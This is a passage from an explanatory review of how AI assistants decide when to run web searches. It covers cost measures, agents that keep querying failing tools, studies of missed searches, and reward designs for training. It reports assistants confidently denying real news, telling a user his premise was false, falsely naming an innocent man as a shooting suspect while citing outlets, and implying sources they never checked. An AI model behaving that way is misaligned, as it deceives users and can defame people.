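These questions also depend little on recent facts. Replacing the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018 lowered average accuracy on the answerable questions only from 71.4% to 71.1%. When a question does depend on recent facts, a model that is reluctant to search may miss an answer it could have found. A model is right to abstain without searching when someone asks who will be US president in 2075. If someone asks who won last month's election, the model can't answer from memory either, but a search would find the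 answer.

### Cost per correct response

Xie and colleagues combine cost and accuracy in a measure they call Tokens Per Correctness (TPC). It divides the total cost of all responses by the number of correct ones, counting a correct abstention as correct:

TPC = Σ (*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*n*) / number of correct responses.

For each question, *g* is the number of tokens the model generates, *x* is the number of input tokens, including search results, and *n* is the number of searches. The sum covers all questions, so wrong responses increase it without increasing the denominator. If a model generates 200 tokens, takes in 2,000 and searches once, the response adds 200 + 500 + 500 = 1,200 to the sum. If every response adds that much and half are correct, the model's TPC is 2,400.

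With search, the average TPC doubled from 382 to 765. It rose almost fivefold for GPT-4o-mini, from 176 to 828, but only 16% for Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode, which already generated a lot of text without searching.

The true increase for cheap models is probably much larger, because the formula undercounts the search fee. The researchers based it on GPT-4o-mini's price of $0.60 per million output tokens and a search price of $5 per 1,000 searches. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens, but the formula counts it as 500, which would suit a model priced at $10 per million. TPC also leaves out the user's waiting time and treats every wrong answer as equally harmful, so it can't replace the break-even rule.

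Extra searches soon stopped raising average accuracy. The researchers gave o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, limits from 0 to 19 searches and averaged its accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. A limit of one search raised the average from 57.4% to 59.9%, and a limit of three raised it to 60.9%. With a limit of 19, the average was 60.1%, and each correct response cost 2.6 times as much as with a limit of one. On answerable questions alone, accuracy kept improving until about seven searches, so the best limit depends on what share of users' questions are unanswerable.

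Xie and colleagues counted the excess directly. They took questions that six models had answered correctly and removed the searches one at a time, starting with the last, to find the smallest number that still gave a correct answer. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% too many, or about one extra search for every four questions. This count also relies on hindsight. If a model guesses correctly after its searches are removed, they all count as excess, even though a sensible user would have wanted the answer checked.

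### Knowing when to stop

After each search result, a model has to decide whether another search is worthwhile. Search tools often fail without an error message. For example, an outdated index may keep returning irrelevant text.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026; not the LiveNewsBench team) tested what agents do in that situation. Each question had its own ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts. To make the search tool fail, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from other questions. An agent could take up to eight actions, including giving its answer. After each result, the researchers asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful, so that asking didn't affect what it did next.

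The agents recognised 97–100% of the bad results as useless, but they rarely stopped searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 (40%) right from memory.

An agent that stops searching may be responding to the number of steps instead of the results. If it answers at step eight after seven useless results, either could be the reason. The researchers therefore compared decisions at the same step between runs where every result had been useless and runs where the latest was useless but an earlier one had helped. An agent that weighs its results should stop and answer more often when every result has been useless. Without help, the four main open models answered slightly less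 often in those runs. Some of this may be sensible, since an agent that has found something useful has more to base an answer on.

Telling the agents more didn't solve the problem. When told they had a limit of eight actions, the smaller models mostly answered on the eighth. When the limit was raised to sixteen, they answered on the sixteenth and, if the tool kept failing, made roughly twice as many calls without getting more answers right. A rule to stop after five useless results partly worked for some models and didn't work for others. Showing the smaller models a running count of useless results didn't make them stop based on that count either.

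Enforcing the rule in software worked better. After five useless results in a row, the software removed the search tool, so the agent could only answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success across six patterns of failure and recovery rose from 50% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly responded to the results without help, but it used up its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule would have stopped it. With the rule, its success on a tool that never recovered rose from 40% to 51%. Its average gain across the six patterns was only two points, which could be due to chance.

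The number five suits this test because the tool either recovered after at most three failures or never recovered. In further trials where the tool recovered later, the rule sometimes made agents give up just before it began to work. A provider would have to choose the number based on how its own search tool has failed in the past.

Answering from memory was also a better fallback here than it would be for current facts, because the questions came from a 2018 collection and their answers have mostly stayed the same. If five searches for company X's chief executive fail, the software should still stop searching, but the agent should tell the user that it could not check the name.

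## When assistants answer from memory although a search was needed

In January 2026, two assistants with search tools denied a major news story, apparently without looking it up. US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied that "Nicolás Maduro has not been captured" and suggested that sensational headlines and social media misinformation might have caused confusion. Perplexity, which is built around web search, told him that "the premise of your question is not supported by credible reporting". The AI critic Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that accurate reports were already online when Barrett asked, and that Claude and Google's assistant answered correctly.

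### Expected behaviour or a product defect

*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model's knowledge ends at its training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT *Wired* used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, calls such failures a product defect. On 5 January the centre gave ChatGPT *Wired*'s prompt, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the centre concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search.

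The cutoff explains why an answer from memory would be wrong, but not why ChatGPT answered from memory. Claude and Google's assistant also ran on models trained before the raid, and they answered correctly.

The Tow Center's own test is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI may have changed something in between. Marcus got a better answer from ChatGPT only a couple of hours after Barrett's question and supposed that OpenAI had patched the problem. His only evidence was the new answer, which chance could also explain. If ChatGPT searches with probability *q* each time someone asks this question, the probability of a miss followed by a search is (1 − *q*) × *q*. That is 25% if it searches half the time and 9% if it searches nine times in ten. Asking the same question twenty times within an hour would have given much stronger evidence.

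ChatGPT's answers still varied after the first day. Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, put the question to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok in a test published by 5 January. It found most of the answers accurate, but considered ChatGPT's ambiguous and close to misinformation.

The Tow Center's description fits better than *Wired*'s, because the companies advertise search as the solution to old training data. *Wired* is right in a limited sense, since any assistant that searches only some of the time will sometimes skip a search it needed. But Perplexity promises content "sourced from the Web in real time", which rules out answers based on last year's facts. OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT will choose when to search, but a question about whether a president has just been captured obviously needs a search. Marcus attributes the error to an inherent limit of "pure" language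 models. The model alone does have that limit, but ChatGPT also has a search tool that could have found the news.

### Questions that say "currently"

In the second part of *Look It Up*, Kale measured how often models skip a search they need, using questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. He took questions about fixed facts, removed the dates and added words such as "currently" or "as of now". For example, "Who was the chief executive of company X in 2021?" became "Who is the current chief executive of company X?" He kept 288 questions whose answers had changed after February 2025, the later of the two models' cutoffs, and whose new answers appeared in the first one or two Google results.

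GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions in November 2025, with up to two searches each and no hint that they should search. The error counts in the table follow from Kale's accuracy figures and his finding that every answer without a search was wrong.

| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 252 (87.5%) | 262 (91.0%) |
| Correct | 197 (68.4%) | 175 (60.8%) |
| Wrong after a search | 55 | 87 |
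| Wrong without a search | 36 | 26 |

Missed searches caused 40% of GPT-5-mini's errors and 23% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, so most errors came after a search. If the models had searched for every question and been right as often as when they did search, accuracy would have risen to about 78% for GPT-5-mini and about 67% for Claude. The 36 searches GPT-5-mini skipped would have cost 36 cents in total, at one cent each.

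Missed searches may account for a somewhat larger share of errors than these figures suggest. Kale graded by exact text match, so some answers in the "wrong after a search" row may have been right. This could not have happened with answers given without a search, because the models could only have known the old facts.

These questions also made the need for a search unusually clear. A model may well skip more searches when a question leaves out "currently".

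### What chat logs show

Logs of real conversations record how often assistants search, but not how often they should have. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 13,929 answers given by models in search mode in March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same question. The logs recorded no web page visits for 15.6% of the answers. The share was 34% for Gemini, 24% for GPT-4o and 2% for Perplexity's Sonar models.

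Many of those answers probably didn't need a search, since users also made requests such as creative writing. The logs may also be incomplete. OpenAI's seemed to list only the pages that an answer cited, and 7% of GPT-4o's citations were missing from them, so GPT-4o may have searched more often than the logs show. Still, the gap between Gemini and Sonar is large, and differences in the questions are unlikely to explain all of it because LMArena gave every question to two models.

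*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations that 613 people donated from their own accounts. ChatGPT searched in 6.1% of turns (a turn is one user message and the reply), Grok in 5.6%, DeepSeek in 4.8% and Claude in 2.6%. Some of the ChatGPT conversations date from 2023, before its search feature took its present form, and the share of turns with a search has since risen on all four platforms.

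Different people use different assistants for different things, so these rates can't show which assistant searches too little. To compare models fairly, Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 opening messages to four newer models through their developer interfaces. The messages came from the ChatGPT logs, and ChatGPT had searched the web when answering half of them. Another OpenAI model scored each answer's factual accuracy out of 5. For messages that had led to a search, the researchers also generated answers with search disabled.

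| Model | Messages with a search | Score with search | Same messages, search disabled | Score on messages it did not search for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. ChatGPT had originally searched for all 500 messages, but GPT-5.3-chat must have answered at least 360 of them without searching. These may not all be missed searches, because some of the original searches may have been unnecessary and some users may have turned search on manually.

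Searching less didn't clearly make the answers worse overall. Across all 1,000 messages, GPT-5.3-chat averaged about 3.90 and Grok-4.3 about 3.95, although Grok searched more than five times as often. The judge came from the same company as GPT-5.3-chat, which could have raised that model's score.

In Amani and colleagues' study, the answers that models gave without a search got the highest scores. The researchers conclude that models are quite good at recognising when they don't need to search, but those answers may have been to easier messages. To find missed searches, the researchers would have had to force a search on the messages each model answered without one and see which answers improved. Wu and colleagues did this with their 500 names, and a search would have improved 94 of the 356 answers that GPT-OSS-120B gave without one. Nobody has published the same check for everyday conversations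 with the leading assistants.

The scores are also rough. In a check of 30 answers, the judge's factual accuracy score was within one point of the human annotators' median only 67% of the time. A judge that relies on its own memory may also accept an outdated answer, because it may have learned the same outdated fact.

### Why a search does not happen

Sometimes nothing in the question suggests that the answer may have changed. In the donated conversations, assistants searched most often when asked about topics such as travel, weather, shopping and events, and least often when asked about programming, mathematics and language. That is mostly sensible, but a programmer who asks how to call a function in a software library rarely says that the answer must be current, even though the latest release may have renamed the function.

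The provider's instructions also affect how often a model searches, though less than the choice of model does. Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI models one another's search instructions, taken from leaked copies. The older o4-mini searched the web in response to 634 of the 1,000 messages with its own instructions, and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's more detailed ones. GPT-5.3-chat never searched in response to more than 169, whichever instructions it had.

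In the Maduro case, the question was plainly about news, but the news seemed false given the model's training data, which covered twelve years of Maduro's rule. Grok made a similar mistake in September 2025, after a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) reports that Grok's account on X called real footage of the shooting "a meme edit" and said Kirk was "fine and active as ever". The reply doesn't show whether Grok had searched. It may have answered from memory or found false posts on X, where rumours were spreading quickly.

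Perplexity not only failed to confirm the capture but told Barrett that his premise was wrong. Simply believing users isn't a reliable fix, because they also get things wrong. When Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real news stories, GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time, even with search on. An assistant should therefore search before it accepts or rejects a premise.

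Routing, a provider's automatic choice of which model, tools and effort a question gets, can also prevent a search before the model has much influence on the decision. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told *Wired* that its system had flagged Barrett's question as "likely fraud". CJR explains that the flag would have given the question less computing power and could have led to an answer from stale data. Perplexity hasn't shown how the flag works, so its explanation is hard to check. The answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", so Perplexity may have used old pages and not just the model's memory.

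If the explanation is right, the quality of an answer can depend on factors unrelated to whether the facts have changed. A user can't see a fraud flag, and someone who rewords the question may get a different answer without knowing why.

Some complaints about Gemini in 2026 suggest another kind of routing, in which the provider withholds the search tool. The AI Downside's *Gemini Often Won't Search the Web — and Won't Tell You It Didn't* (2026), a post on a blog that collects AI failures, describes a test by a Reddit user. Gemini searched when the user asked about the weather in English, but not when they typed only "sää", the Finnish word for weather. Its visible reasoning reportedly included a statement that it didn't have the tool. The post also relies on leaked instructions that the blog couldn't verify, and according to the post, Google hasn't explained the behaviour. One user's test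 is weak evidence, particularly if the English question was longer than one word. Someone could check the claim fairly easily by asking equivalent questions in several languages, many times each.

The user may have search switched off without realising it. Vonk (2026) writes in *Which AI assistant?* that Claude users turn search on for each conversation from a menu, and that Claude answers from memory if they leave it off.

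Even if a model tries to search, a technical fault can stop it. On LiveNewsBench, for example, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote malformed tool calls, though such errors may be much less common when one company builds both the model and the tool. A usage limit can also block a search without the application detecting it.

An answer is most misleading when it implies that the assistant has checked and it hasn't. Perplexity's phrase "not supported by credible reporting" sounds like the result of a search. After the Kirk shooting, Grok falsely named a retired banker in Toronto as a suspect and attributed this to outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*. A model is trained on thousands of articles containing phrases like "according to CNN", so it can write them without opening CNN's website.

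Models can also produce web addresses from memory. In the donated conversations, 8,930 of the 168,510 addresses that ChatGPT cited hadn't appeared in its search results. Amani and colleagues found that 89% of these addresses still worked, so a working link doesn't prove that the model read the page before answering.

### Whether missed searches have become rarer

Most of the evidence suggests that assistants now skip fewer necessary searches on questions that are clearly about recent events. In Kale's November 2025 test, two models skipped 9% and 12.5% of the searches they needed. In Braintrust's August 2026 test, newer models answered fewer than 1% of the news questions without searching. The tests used different questions and models, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

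Suzgun and colleagues' test from February 2026 is consistent with this. Four of the six systems correctly answered more than 90% of questions about that day's news. The researchers attributed 581 errors to a failure to find relevant material, a category that includes finding nothing. Even if all of those errors came from skipped searches, they would amount to only 4.6% of the 12,600 answers. The models may have skipped more searches and still guessed correctly, since they could choose from five options. The researchers also gave the models more help than most users do, by stating the date in the questions and asking for sources.

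In the donated conversations, assistants searched more over time, and models built for longer reasoning searched more than others. But newer models don't always search more. GPT-5.3-chat, released in March 2026, searched on 140 of the 1,000 messages, while the older GPT-4.1-mini searched on 417. A user who switched from the older model to the newer one might have had fewer needless searches, more missed ones, or both.

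GPT-5.3-chat isn't among the strongest models of late 2026 either, and there is no comparable test of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra in ordinary conversation. Repeating Kale's test with his original questions wouldn't show whether these two models search when they need to, because their training data includes material from well after November 2025 and they could answer many of the questions correctly from memory. A new test would need to ask about facts that changed in the past few months, and it should leave the word "currently" out of half the questions.

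As search has spread, chatbots have become less likely to say they have no recent information, which at least lets the user know to look elsewhere. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots with prompts about false news claims. In August 2024 they declined to answer 31% of the time, and a year later they never did. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Many of those errors may have come from unreliable pages the chatbots found, so the rise doesn't show that missed searches became more common.

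### How to spot a missed search

Most assistants show their sources when they search. Vonk reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT and Gemini put a "Sources" button under the answer, that Perplexity puts numbered references in the text, and that, according to its documentation, Claude cites sources in answers that use search. If an answer about something current has none of these, the assistant may well have answered from memory.

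A missing source doesn't prove that an assistant answered from memory. In Strauss and colleagues' 2025 logs, Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers, even though it had visited web pages for about two-thirds of them. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro gave no source in about 15% of its answers, despite instructions to cite any it had used, but it was still right 94% of the time overall.

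The next table lists some signs of a missed search and what a user can try.

| What the user sees | Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| An undated answer with no sources | Nothing in the question suggested that the facts might have changed | Ask for a web search and for the answer as of today's date |
| A denial of something that several news outlets report | The event happened after the model's cutoff | Ask for a search about the event, without arguing over whether it happened |
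| No sources in any answer, however recent the topic | Search is off or unavailable | Check the search setting, then start a new conversation |
| A different answer when the user rewords the question or changes language | Routing, or chance variation between answers | Ask in a full sentence, and compare with another assistant |
| "According to recent reports", but no links | The model may have written the phrase from memory | Ask for links, then open them and check their dates |

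A direct request such as "Search the web for who runs company X today" is usually better than "Are you sure?", which doesn't mention a search, so the model may repeat or change its answer from memory. If the assistant replies that it has searched, the user should still look for a link.

The date on the linked page matters as much as the link, because an article from March can't show that company X still had the same chief executive in December. A reader can check the company's own leadership page in less than a minute, even if the assistant's search tool is off.

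Developers can see in their logs which searches ran. They can collect questions whose answers changed recently and count how many the assistant answers without a successful search. They can also take a random sample of ordinary questions the assistant answered without a successful search, force a search for each, and have a person compare the old and new answers. If 20 answers out of 1,000 change from wrong to right, the assistant is failing to run a needed search on roughly 2% of the questions it answers from memory.

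## Teaching and instructing models to search at the right time

If an assistant keeps answering from memory when it should search, its developer can add instructions, let the model reason for longer, or train it to better judge when to search. Instructions require almost no effort to add and take effect immediately. Training requires thousands of practice questions and a lot of computing, and it can go wrong in ways that are harder to notice.

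### Instructions

Before each conversation, providers insert a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions. It should at least state today's date and the model's training cutoff, and it can list the kinds of questions that always need a search. A 100-token rule costs less than a tenth of a cent each time GPT-6.2 Astra processes it.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian edition of its page of published system prompts, reproduces a prompt from 9 November. The prompt gives Claude the date and a knowledge cutoff of the end of May 2026. Claude should answer as a well-informed person from May would when talking to someone from today. If a user asks who holds an office, Claude should give the last name it knows, warn that it may be out of date and suggest a web search. It also "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it can't check. An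 assistant that followed this rule would not have told *Wired*'s editor that Maduro was still free.

Another rule requires Claude to search whenever it can. If a user asks how much of an over-the-counter medicine to give a child, Claude should find the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't, it should not give a number from memory. These doses rarely change, but a small error could seriously harm a toddler, so searching is worthwhile even when the remembered dose is probably right.

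Anthropic also writes recent facts into the prompt. In June 2026, US export controls led it to suspend two of its models for almost three weeks. This happened after Opus 5's cutoff, so the prompt describes the suspension and tells Claude not to deny it. According to Willison, the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise have denied this. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which had a later cutoff. Claude can use these facts without searching, but someone has to notice each event and add it to the prompt.

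The published system prompts reveal little about how Anthropic tells Claude to search. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the published versions for current models come from some chats with web search turned off, and that the company doesn't publish the versions for chats with search on. Willison adds that the published prompts leave out the tool descriptions. An earlier edition of the page, Anthropic's *System Prompts*, includes two rules from April 2026 that told Claude Opus 4.7 to look up missing information before asking the user for it, and to search again if the results were off target.

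### Testing an instruction to search

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight leading models with a prompt that included the date, the model's cutoff, and an instruction to search before answering if a fact might have changed since the cutoff. The questions concerned people who had died or left office between February and June 2026, after every cutoff the developers had reported.

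The researchers asked about each change directly and indirectly. For example, the painter David Hockney died on 11 June 2026. The direct question was whether he was alive. The indirect one was a request for veteran British artists, known for iPad landscapes, whom a gallery could commission for a new piece. An answer failed if it recommended Hockney. The researchers first put each indirect request to the model three times with search off and kept it only if the model recommended the person every time, so a model that never searched would score close to zero on these requests.

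The table shows selected results for deaths, with the same prompt and search tool for every model. At low effort, most of the models did no reasoning before answering.

| Model | Direct question, low effort | Recommendation, low effort | Recommendation, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 26.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 35.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% |
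| GLM-5.1 | 94.5% | 66.5% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.5% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.5% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

The models nearly always found out about a death when asked about it, but they often recommended the dead person when asked only for a recommendation. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no searches on 68% of the recommendation requests, despite the instruction. When it searched at least twice, it got 79% right.

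The instruction covered all of these requests, but to apply it, a model had to infer that commissioning a painting requires a living painter. Even at high effort, Qwen3.7-Max ran four searches about British artists and iPad landscapes, then recommended Hockney without checking whether he was alive.

Models did better with people who had left office than with people who had died. At low effort, the median drop from the direct question to the recommendation was 13 percentage points for people who had left office and 42.5 for people who had died. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models more readily check who holds an office because officeholders change routinely.

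The researchers didn't test the same setup without the instruction, so the results don't show how much it helped. It wasn't enough to make up for other differences between setups. With Anthropic's own search tool and default instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 58.5% of the low-effort recommendations right, more than twice its score with the researchers' prompt and tool.

The test also includes only people whose situation had changed, so it can't show how often such a check would find no change. Suppose an 88-year-old, as Hockney was, has a 14% chance of dying within a year. The chance that he has died by five months after the cutoff is about 6%. If a correction is worth 50 cents, searching is a borderline choice under the break-even rule, but a gallery about to write to him would value the correction much more. An instruction that lists only fast-changing facts, such as prices and officeholders,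 would not cover this case.

A broader instruction could be to verify everything the answer relies on. Phukan and colleagues expect this to help but to require many checks. For example, a model that recommends five officials would need ten checks to confirm that each is alive and still in office. It would also have to replace any official it rejects and check the replacement.

Sun and colleagues found that instructions to use fewer searches can make models skip ones they need. Zhang and colleagues studied agents with failing search tools and told the agents that each call subtracted 0.05 from their score and a correct answer added 1. The smaller models were also told they had a limit of eight actions, but they still waited until the last one to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, regardless of how good its search results were.

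Allowing models to answer from memory also had uneven effects. It hardly changed two of the small models, but Qwen3-8B began to answer too early. In runs where the search tool would have started working again after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of the questions before getting any real results. Developers therefore have to test each instruction again on every new model.

### More reasoning

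Changing a setting can make a model reason for longer before it answers, with no extra training. In the *BlindToChange* test, higher reasoning effort raised accuracy on recommendations by a median of 31.5 points for people who had died and 9 points for people who had left office.

Nearly all of the improvement came from models running searches they had previously skipped. With the shared search tool, failures in which the model ran no relevant search fell by an average of 28.9 points on questions about deaths, and accuracy rose by 28.1 points. Kimi K2.6 gained nothing, because it already made few such mistakes at low effort.

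The drawback of high effort is that it costs more and takes longer. At that setting, GPT-5.4 ran a median of 16 searches for each recommendation request about deaths. At OpenAI's price of $10 per 1,000 searches, that would be 16 cents per request, plus the charge for the extra text. A provider could save the high setting for requests that need it, but those are hard to recognise. For example, nothing in a request for iPad artists indicates that one of them has died.

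High effort didn't close the gap either. With the developers' own search tools, the median drop from the direct question to the recommendation was still 27.5 points for deaths. All these models came out in the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### Training on examples

In supervised training, a developer collects inputs with the desired responses and adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. Self-RAG, which Akari Asai and colleagues presented in 2024, used this approach to train a model to write special tokens that indicated, at each step, whether to retrieve and whether the retrieved text supported what it had written. FLARE had relied on a probability threshold to decide when to retrieve.

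*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) trained models to choose between four responses: answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for a missing detail, and saying that the available tools can't answer the question. For instance, a model that can only look up student records should say it can't help when a user asks for the students' grades.

The examples came from existing collections of questions and correct tool calls. An open model, Mixtral 8x22B, removed any question that a sufficiently knowledgeable model could answer without a tool. It then produced up to three versions of each remaining question: the original, which called for a tool; one that left out a necessary detail, so the right response was to ask for it; and one on a related subject that the tool didn't cover, so the right response was to decline. Mixtral also wrote wrong responses to each version.

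Using this material, the team compared ordinary supervised training on the correct responses with preference training, in which the model is shown a right and a wrong response to the same question and learns to favour the right one. The results below are for a model with 8 billion weights.

| Training | Chose the right kind of response | Called a tool that didn't exist, when given none | Correct tool calls on a separate test |
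|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool-calling examples | 49.1% | 19% | 62.2% |
| With *When2Call* examples added | 68.2% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| Followed by *When2Call* preference training | 70.0% | 1.2% | 62.5% |

The added examples improved the choice by 19 points, but correct tool calls on the separate test fell by almost five, apparently because the model had become too reluctant to call tools. Preference training avoided that loss for this model, though a smaller one still lost about four points. Ross and colleagues trained each model in three to four hours on 64 processors, which is much less computing than building a leading model from scratch requires.

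The main weakness of *When2Call* for teaching search is that every question in it requires a tool, so a direct answer is always wrong and the model gets no practice at recognising when its memory is good enough. A developer could add questions that the model can already answer, but would have to choose them separately for each model, because models differ in which questions they can answer. A developer could also leave the model's weights unchanged and train only a small predictor on its hidden states, as Wu and colleagues did.

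### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of good choices. The model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more probable. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, applied this to search as follows:

1. The model gets a question, with instructions to reason, to search if it lacks some knowledge, and then to answer.
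2. The model searches as often as it chooses, until it gives an answer or reaches the limit on actions.
3. A program compares the answer with a reference answer. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.
4. In one version, the software compares several attempts at the same question and makes what the model wrote in the above-average ones more probable. It leaves the search results out of this step, because the model didn't write them.

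Jin and colleagues report that Search-R1 raised accuracy by 41% for a model with 7 billion weights and by 20% for one with 3 billion, relative to other ways of using retrieval. In a separate comparison across seven question collections, *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-weight model averaged 18% without search, 28% with ordinary retrieval, and between 40% and 53% with different versions of Search-R1.

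The Search-R1 reward gives a correct answer 1 whether the model remembered it or searched four times, so training doesn't discourage needless searches. It also doesn't encourage the model to give up on a failing tool. When Zhang and colleagues tested a Search-R1 agent with failing tools, it mostly kept searching.

The reward also favours guessing over abstaining. "I don't know" scores 0, as does a wrong name, while a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average. Searching scores higher than guessing if it finds the answer more than 20% of the time. But if searches often fail, or the model rarely tries them during training, the model may become more likely to guess, because a lucky answer from memory gets the full reward. *ReSearch* (2025) has much the same weakness because its reward depends only on how well the final answer matches the reference and whether the model followed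 the required format.

### Charging for searches

The simplest correction is to subtract a charge for each search. Suppose a model can name the chief executive of a company correctly 85% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after one search. Its average reward under two different charges would be:

- **Charge of 0.05:** searching earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and memory earns 0.85, so the model learns to search.
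- **Charge of 0.20:** searching earns 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 and memory earns 0.85, so the model learns not to.

With the higher penalty for searching, the provider would run 100 fewer searches per 100 such questions, but users would get ten more wrong names. Reporting only the average number of searches would make this look like an improvement.

By the break-even rule, the charge should equal the cost of a search divided by the value of a correct answer. At 2 cents per search, that is 0.04 for the ordinary question in the earlier example and 0.002 for the tax deadline question, where a correct answer is worth $10. A model trained with a single charge of 0.04 would learn to skip a search that raised its accuracy on tax deadlines from 97% to 99%, even though that 2-cent search would be worth 20 cents. To avoid this, a developer would have to vary the charge with the stakes during training, or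 add instructions for high-stakes questions, like Anthropic's rule on children's medicine.

The effects of too high a penalty for searching can also be hard to reverse. If a model has stopped searching and gets every attempt at a question wrong, all its attempts earn the same reward. Search-R1 compares each attempt's reward with the average, so training on that question doesn't push the model to start searching again.

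Some methods try to penalize only searches that add nothing. *StepSearch* (2025) scores each round of searching, raising the reward for new information and lowering it for redundancy. This discourages repetitive searches, but the required format includes at least one round of searching, so the model can't learn to answer from memory alone.

*SAAS* (2026) trains a model to decide both whether to search and how much. During training, the current model attempts each question several times with search disabled and several times with search available. Comparing the two groups shows whether it needed to search and how much searching was enough, and the reward then discourages searching more than that. Wu and colleagues measured need and utility in a similar way, but *SAAS* feeds the results back into training. The comparison has to continue throughout training, because a question that needs a search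 at first may not need one later. The method performed worse when its developers left out this updating.

### Practice questions with fixed answers

All these rewards rely on a reference answer, which never changes in most training sets, partly because of the cost of searching. In *SearchGym*, Zhang and colleagues calculate that one pass through 30,000 questions, with eight attempts each and three searches per attempt, takes 720,000 searches. They put the fees at over $500, and at OpenAI's retail price the total would be $7,200. Search-R1 avoided fees by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to answer questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

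Pletenev and colleagues found that some of those questions have answers that change. An outdated reference answer does more harm in training than in a test, because training makes the old answer more probable. If the model searches an old copy of Wikipedia, the results agree with the outdated answer, so the model is rewarded for searching but penalised for giving a newer answer it already knows.

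Removing such questions would make the rewards accurate but leave the model's training incomplete. The model would learn that searching helps with obscure subjects, which it recalls poorly, and adds nothing for famous ones. It would not be trained on any question that it used to answer correctly and now gets wrong.

A penalty for searching makes this worse. Suppose that in training the model names the chief executive of a famous company correctly 99% of the time, with or without a search, because the reference answers are as old as its memory. With a penalty of 0.04, searching gets an average reward of 0.95 and answering from memory gets 0.99, so the model learns to skip the search. If chief executives stay for seven years on average, its memory will be right only about 93% of the time five months after the cutoff. Searching would then score higher, but the model has already been trained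 to answer from memory. *SAAS* has the same problem, since the model's attempts without search would keep matching the old reference answer.

*SearchGym* trains models to search a set of about 3,600 generated documents on fictional people and organisations, using over 41,000 questions about them. The model can't have learned these facts earlier, so it has to search, and the reference answers always match the documents. On real questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 58.6% across the seven collections, compared with 54.6% for one trained on the live web. But the fictional facts never change, and the model gets no practice at deciding when to rely on its memory, because its memory is useless for every training question.

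*Temp-R1* (2026) comes closer by using reinforcement learning on facts that carry dates. This can teach a model to find who held a post in a given year. It doesn't teach the model to suspect that a name it remembers is out of date, because the training facts needn't have changed since the model's cutoff. Phukan and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still describe training agents to decide what to verify as a promising direction rather than something anyone has done.

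Their method could supply the practice questions. They took 2,829 deaths and departures from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had a model write 14,145 requests that depended on them. A developer could reward a model for leaving out people who were no longer available, and penalize it slightly for each search. The training set would also need similar requests about people whose situation hadn't changed, or the model might learn to check everyone. Testing would require events from after the training period, since a model could otherwise score well without searching if it had already learned that Hockney was dead.

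Updating the weights with recent news is the most expensive option, although the provider pays for the training only once, however many people use the model. Phukan and colleagues point out that it could also help a model decide when to search. News of an upcoming election or a politician's failing health, for example, gives the model a reason to check who holds the office now.

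## What goes wrong after the search has begun

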